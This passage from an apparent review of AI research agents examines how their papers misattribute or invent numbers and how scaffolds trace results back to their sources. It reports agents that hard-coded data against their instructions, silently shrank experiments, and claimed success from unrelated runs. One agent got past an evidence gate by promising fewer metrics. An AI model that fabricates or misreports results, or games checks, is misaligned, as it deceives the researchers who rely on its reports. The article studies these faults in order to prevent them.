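The high rate of chance matches also affects the four-in-five result. If agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, and 88% of invented values match something, about 47 would have turned up in the files anyway, and the annotators labelled exactly 47 "wrong source". The label fits both a value that an agent copied from the wrong run and an invented value that happens to occur on an unrelated line. For example, one paper reported that its method multiplied the number of quantum gates by 1.57, and the matching entry was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds.

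However, coincidence is unlikely to explain all the matches. Sixteen of the 53 unsupported numbers fitted an entry better than all ten of their decoys did. Deliberately wrong values did this only 3.8% of the time, so 53 invented numbers should produce about two such cases. Seven of the 16 are certified numbers, which the sample over-represents, but the other nine are far more than chance would produce. A few may be round numbers like 0.1000, which often match settings.

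Some of the unsupported numbers are therefore almost certainly real results reported in the wrong place. But the 81% measures how often the value appears in the files, not how often the agent took it from there. Annotators could estimate how many matches are coincidental by labelling a mixture of reported numbers and deliberately wrong ones without knowing which were which. The "not found" label is uncertain too, because an agent may have calculated a value while writing and never saved it.

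The labels can also miss numbers invented before the writing starts. Qiu and colleagues describe agents that wrote a plausible simulation, ran into errors or slow code, and filled the required data files with hard-coded values or fitted curves. In one physics task, the agent's plotting scripts bypassed the simulation and generated the data from decay formulas with hard-coded constants. Several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude. The instructions had forbidden hard-coded outputs. A paper that quoted such a file would pass the simple search, and if the file had clear labels, the checker would probably certify its numbers.

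The checker also skips whole numbers, because most are counts or years. But the benchmark's judge often objected to claims involving whole numbers, such as 400 training epochs when the logs showed 320, or ten seeds when the agent had run nine. About half of the papers claimed work that the agent had not done, which is fabrication even if every decimal in the paper is real. However, Lee and colleagues found only two papers that presented hard-coded results as computed.

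Another audit also found few invented results. Of the 96 repositories that Shen and colleagues could verify, one had hard-coded results and none had a fabricated dataset, while ten implemented a method substantially different from the one described. But invention may be more common among the repositories they couldn't verify, which were almost as numerous.

By contrast, Chen and colleagues found invented data in most of the tasks they examined, although with an older model. In their tests and the physics tasks, agents invented data after a run failed. Agents may be more likely to invent a result when they have none, while having hundreds of results gives them more chances to pick the wrong one. This would explain why the studies disagree, but nobody has tested it with the same model in both situations.

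The evidence for the split also comes from a single benchmark, whose agents knew in advance that their numbers had to be traceable to the logs. Both annotators belonged to the research team. They initially agreed on 41 of the 48 numbers that both labelled. The first annotator then revised four labels after a consistency review with an AI assistant, which raised agreement to 45. When that annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source".

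### Keeping the source with the number

A scaffold can avoid much of this investigation by recording the source of each result when the run produces it. Each entry should name the run, method, dataset, metric and seed, and state whether the value is a mean, a standard deviation or a single result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend using descriptive labels and inserting values from the result files instead of retyping them. They expect this to remove most of the misattribution they saw, but they did not test it.

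One agent reported a standard deviation as an error even though its label contained "std", so a program has to compare the label with the claim. If the paper's source code refers to an entry by name, the program can detect that a standard deviation is about to go into a column of means.

Keeping runs separate also helps. One system compared in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) supplied 50 separate packages, each with the notebooks, transcripts and files from a single line of work. Another, a plain coding agent, left the whole project's logs, code and outputs in one directory. An auditor has far more chances to find a matching but irrelevant number in the single directory.

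*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that puts every value from a run into a registry, which the writing agent can read but not change. The scaffold builds the results tables from this registry. After the agent drafts the paper, the scaffold checks each number against the entries for the experimental condition that the text describes, so a value from another condition should not pass. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results has no match, the scaffold rejects the paper. It replaces unmatched numbers elsewhere with a visible placeholder.

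Liu, Qiu and colleagues also ran the system without this check on the same ten topics, keeping the best of three attempts on each. The number of papers that reached the acceptance score rose from three to five, but a manual audit found that three of those five contained values absent from every record. The audit found no such values when the check was on. This is one of the few ablations in which the papers were inspected as well as scored, and the score alone would have favoured the version without the check. However, the audit was for the same fault that the check blocks, and they do not report how many numbers from the wrong condition got through.

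A verifier can also require the model to give the exact location of the evidence for every claim, so the source doesn't have to be guessed from shared words. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system that works this way. A program retrieves the content at each location and compares exact values, while a separate model call judges claims that need interpretation. In one example, a saved report gave a spending total of $1,147, but the account data the agent had retrieved showed $1,832.48. Sauron caught 97% of deliberately inserted faults and raised false alarms on 2% of clean cases. These were personal-assistant tasks, and checking a research paper would require many more judgments about whether a run matches the experiment described.

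For existing papers without such records, the scaffold should mark an uncertified number as unresolved and send it, along with the closest entries, to a human reviewer. The reviewer can correct the number, find its source or request a new run. Asking the writing agent to fix the number could lead it to choose whichever entry satisfies the checker.

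## Does a traceable result make a sound experiment?

A scaffold can copy every number in a paper from the right run and still produce a paper whose experiments don't support its conclusions. Ding and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes its method, its dataset and a hyperparameter together, then credits the improvement to the method. The improvement is real, but any of the three changes could have caused it. Current systems can calculate a p-value automatically but have no comparable way to decide whether the test was appropriate or the sample large enough.

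### Code that runs without testing the claim

In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce 30 well-known machine-learning methods. Each method has a published paper, so the researchers could compare what the agent did with what the experiment required. When an experiment was hard to run, agents took four kinds of shortcut. They shrank the dataset, cut the training short, replaced a failed component with a function that looked up the answer, or drew a conclusion from a run too small for the method's advantage to appear. The code still ran and produced plausible results.

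In runs with their own scaffold, Yu and colleagues found at least one fault in 17 of 30. Some runs had several.

| Fault | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the experiment never ran | 16 | The agent tested one of three settings for DDIM, a fast image generator, and never ran the slower method it should beat |
| The agent changed the procedure without saying so | 6 | After a download failed, it trained PEGASUS, a summarisation model, from scratch instead of using the pretrained version |
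| The core of the method was missing or replaced | 5 | In a system that retrieves documents and writes answers, a text lookup replaced the part that writes |
| Small scale reversed the conclusion | 4 | An image model that depends on large-scale pretraining lost to older networks on a small dataset |
| Results had unexpected names | 2 | The agent saved accuracy as "acc", and the checking program missed it |

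One agent was reproducing PPO, a method for training models by trial and error. All nine of its runs on continuous-control tasks crashed. Its report still claimed success at continuous control, citing results from CartPole, a simple balancing task with discrete actions. The CartPole results were real, so a check that only required a finished run to support the claim would have passed it.

Some of these faults come from the task rather than the agent. The paper's example task description allows 18 hours on a laptop graphics card and permits smaller batches and less training. If a method needs more than that to show its advantage, even an honest agent will reach a false conclusion unless it reports that the test was too small.

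### A contract for the experiment

As a remedy, Yu and colleagues propose a scaffold called ABE-Ralph. It starts from a contract that lists the paper's claims, datasets, baselines and essential components, along with the expected results and the computing budget. The agent then works through fixed steps. It must find the real dataset before it writes code, and it tries the code on five to ten samples before the full run. If the graphics card runs out of memory, the agent may process fewer images at a time but may not shrink them.

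After the run, one check covers the numerical results, a language model compares the report with the original claims, and a program searches the code for the essential components. The agent can then revise the code and run it again, for a limited number of rounds.

Yu and colleagues compared ABE-Ralph with Claude Code, which received equivalent instructions in its prompt. This is a useful control because any difference should come from ABE-Ralph's steps and checks rather than extra information. ABE-Ralph scored 58.8 out of 100 overall, and Claude Code scored 51.0. On alignment with the original method, ABE-Ralph scored 90 and Claude Code 78. Completeness contributed at least half of the overall gap, with ABE-Ralph scoring 46 and every other system below 32.

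These scores come from the researchers' own scoring program, which rewards much the same things the contract requires, so they are not an independent audit. The 17 faulty runs are all from ABE-Ralph, and without the same count for Claude Code, we can't tell whether the contract made shortcuts rarer. A language model that reviewed the finished work gave every system less than 15 out of 100.

Yu and colleagues switched off the checks one at a time. The score fell by 5.5 points without the language model's review, 1.6 without the code check and 0.7 without the numerical check. They conclude that the review matters most, but switching it off also removed the instructions to look for root causes, so the score may have fallen because the agent revised less. The complete system scored only 44.2 in this experiment, compared with 58.8 in the main one, and they do not explain the difference.

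The checks may also be weaker than they sound. In the paper's pseudocode, the numerical check confirms only that the results file mentions each dataset and the method. The code check confirms that each component appears in the main script, so it would pass a component that the agent defined but never called, one of the faults Shen and colleagues list.

A contract of this kind also has to be based on a published paper. An agent with a new question has no such paper, and if it writes its own contract, it can specify an experiment that is too small.

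### Six days on two open questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports six-day trials in which agents worked without a reference on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers. In this design, which the researchers call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't have seen the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

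One question was whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to raise an alarm when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, becomes less accurate on new data. Each agent had $3,000 for model calls, separate credit for GPUs, and access to the web and several AI reviewers.

The agents' engineering was sound. They reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied a script to reproduce all the results. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

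The TabPFN reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few warning signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal could work. The other reviewer thought the traits were hand-picked and the choices of method bizarre. Tracing the results would not have answered these objections, because they concern what the agents chose to test and what they inferred from it.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. However, the agents' own AI reviewer raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds.

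### What a scaffold could do about the five faults

The researchers trace the rejections to five faults. The last column of the table suggests what a scaffold might do about each.

| Fault | What the agents did | Possible change to the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgment of the standard | Treated small, hand-made or synthetic datasets as enough to settle a question | Set minimum data and sample sizes before the run |
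| Uncreative response to criticism | Added caveats instead of redesigning the experiment | Demand a new experiment, though the model must still think of one |
| Poor backtracking | Dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards | After repeated rejections, start a new agent that has not seen the failed approach |
| Poor use of resources | Finished with more than half of the money for model calls unspent | Reserve part of the budget for each stage |
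| Drift from instructions | Exceeded the page limit and cut exploration short | Enforce such rules with a program |

Drift looks the easiest to fix, since a program can count pages. The trials included a rule that the agent had to explore for 48 hours before writing the paper. But a subagent could end that period early by judging the exploration sufficient, so the rule still depended on a model. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

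The use of resources is harder to fix. When the researchers repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol, the scaffold restarted the agent whenever it stopped with money and time left. The restarts prevented underspending, but the agent still planned poorly. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing.

The researchers also asked another model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold using logs from the pilot runs. Like the agents, it drew a large conclusion from too little data. It made sweeping changes based on a single run, and none of them seemed to address the main problems.

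A scaffold could catch some of these mistakes with a standard calculation. Suppose a new method improves accuracy by δ points and the random seed shifts each run with a standard deviation of σ points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the agent needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

runs of each method. If δ and σ are both one point, that is 16 runs. With three runs of each, the chance of detecting the improvement is only about 23%, so the agent would discard a good idea roughly three times in four.

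A program could do this calculation before it lets an agent abandon a hypothesis. That might have slowed the TabPFN agent, which rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours. The calculation would not have shown whether the agent's data suited the question, which was one of the reviewers' main complaints.

### More hardware or better habits

Better hardware did not raise Codex's average score, as it should have if agents run small experiments because they lack computing power. Zhang and colleagues repeated Codex's eight GPU topics, three times each, on H100 processors instead of a slower A6000, and its average score from reviewers with file access went from about 4.5 to 4.26. The paper gives the number of H100s as eight in one place and one in another.

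The drop is too small to show that better hardware lowers scores. If these scores vary as much as the Stanford reviewer's scores for Codex did, the drop is about one standard error. But a large benefit is unlikely, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the limiting factor is Codex's experimental design.

That conclusion may not extend to Claude Code and Kimi Code, which the test did not include. Codex's papers were underpowered almost as often on topics that needed only a CPU (40.0%) as on GPU topics (41.7%), so hardware was unlikely to be the cause. For Claude Code, the rate rose from 13.3% on CPU topics to 33.3% on GPU topics, and for Kimi Code from 66.7% to 91.7%, so these two agents had more to gain from faster processors.

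Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, changed how agents used their hardware. They gave each agent eight H200 processors and 12 hours to improve on the best published models for 20 scientific benchmarks. Most of the gains came from routine tuning. Agents left processors idle, overestimated the novelty of their ideas, and soon turned to small variations.

The researchers then gave two of the agents add-on skills with instructions for developing ideas, managing experiments and working through a checklist at set times. The average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 4.4% to 8.1% for Codex. The interventions also became more varied and more specific to the scientific problem.

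This is some of the best evidence that a scaffold can make agents explore more widely. A separate agent calculated the scores on test data that the working agent could not read, so the gains do not depend on a reviewer's opinion. However, a doubled average need not mean that most results improved, because two benchmarks, with gains of 64.4% and 46.4%, supplied more than half of Claude's original average of 10.4%. Each task also had a fixed measure of success, which the agents in the six-day trials lacked.

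### Making agents try to refute their claims

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that agents should focus on finding ways a claim could fail. Researchers have always known they should do this, but every extra check took time they could have spent on the next paper. Agents can run the checks with almost none of their time, so skipping them is harder to excuse. Fa and Culjak would treat a result as incomplete until it includes the best attempt to disprove it.

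In a demonstration of this danger, two agents analyzed the same US health survey with opposite goals. The first had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the second had to find no link. Both had to make defensible choices about whom to include and what to adjust for. The first found that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068). The second found no significant association (p = 0.855). A tracing program could have linked both results to real analyses.

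The two results conflict less than Fa and Culjak suggest. In the same units, the second agent's confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.050 points to a rise of 0.060. That range includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect the first one found. The example still illustrates shallow work well, because it shows that an agent can get a desired answer by choosing a weak test.

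An agent could also keep running tests until one supports its claim. Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, a system by Huang and colleagues that guards against this by converting each p-value into an e-value. If the claim is false, each e-value averages at most 1, so the system can multiply the e-values from successive tests, and the product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

One standard way to convert a p-value to an e-value is e = 1/(2√p). A test with p = 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and two such tests give 25, enough to accept the claim. If a third test with p = 0.5 came between them, the product would be only 17.7, so an unsuccessful test counts against the claim. The guarantee holds only if the system includes every test and each test is valid. It would fail if the agent tried ten ways of analysing the data and recorded only the best.

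According to Fa and Culjak, POPPER judged hypotheses about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in a fraction of the time. This suggests the approach is feasible, but Fa and Culjak did not measure whether it leads agents to publish fewer false claims. POPPER works only with existing databases, so it can't run a new laboratory experiment to decide between two explanations. Agents that study machine learning can run the deciding experiment themselves, as ScientistTwo did with its ablations.

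### Making agents persist

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) comes closer to measuring a remedy for shallow work, although it does not test adversarial agents. It studies Station, a system in which six agents choose their own directions and read one another's results. Du and Chung took research questions from three published papers, withheld the findings, and counted how many findings the agents rediscovered.

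It also has two mechanisms to stop agents from drifting towards easier questions. A supervisor agent makes each of the others propose a direction and stay with it for a set period. Every 50 turns, the agents must also pause to consider questions such as whether a human researcher would find their work important.

Du and Chung removed both mechanisms on one task, which asked whether a game-playing program forms internal plans. The share of the 11 findings that the agents recovered fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The loss was especially large for findings that required the agents to alter the program's plans and observe how its behaviour changed. Such experiments build on earlier results, so the larger loss there is evidence that the mechanisms made the research deeper.

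Each version ran only three times, on a single task based on a paper Chung co-wrote. A language model graded the reports against a list of findings, and a blinded expert largely agreed with its grades, but this grading might not reveal invented evidence. Du and Chung removed both mechanisms together, so we can't tell which one helped.

Forcing an agent to persist could backfire if it has chosen a bad idea. In the six-day trials, the agents gave up their ambitious ideas too early, then held on to weaker ones for days. A commitment period would have helped with the first problem but made the second worse. Station reduces the risk by having several agents pursue different directions, but the agents can still choose badly. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 proposals that went beyond the paper's findings and gave 75% of them only 1 or 2 out of 5.

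### Do integrity checks make studies smaller?

An agent that has to support every claim might claim less. Codex seems to be an example, since its ResearchArena papers rarely conflicted with their files but were often underpowered. 87% of the papers were empirical studies, and Zhang and colleagues think Codex achieved integrity by giving up breadth.

This is only a correlation. All three agents worked under the same rules, so the comparison can't show what stricter checks would do. The results also don't fit a simple trade-off between the two measures, since Kimi Code did worst on both.

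There are more direct signs that scrutiny can shrink a study. EviBound's agent got past a gate by promising fewer metrics, and in the six-day trials, agents answered fundamental criticism by narrowing their claims until the paper was honest but uninteresting. Automated reviewers may encourage this, because Zhang and colleagues found that such reviewers gave credit for honesty about negative results where human reviewers would not.

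Blocking the writing stage while planned runs are missing would not prevent this, because the agent could still plan too little. Someone other than the agent therefore has to judge, before any results come in, whether the plan could answer the question.
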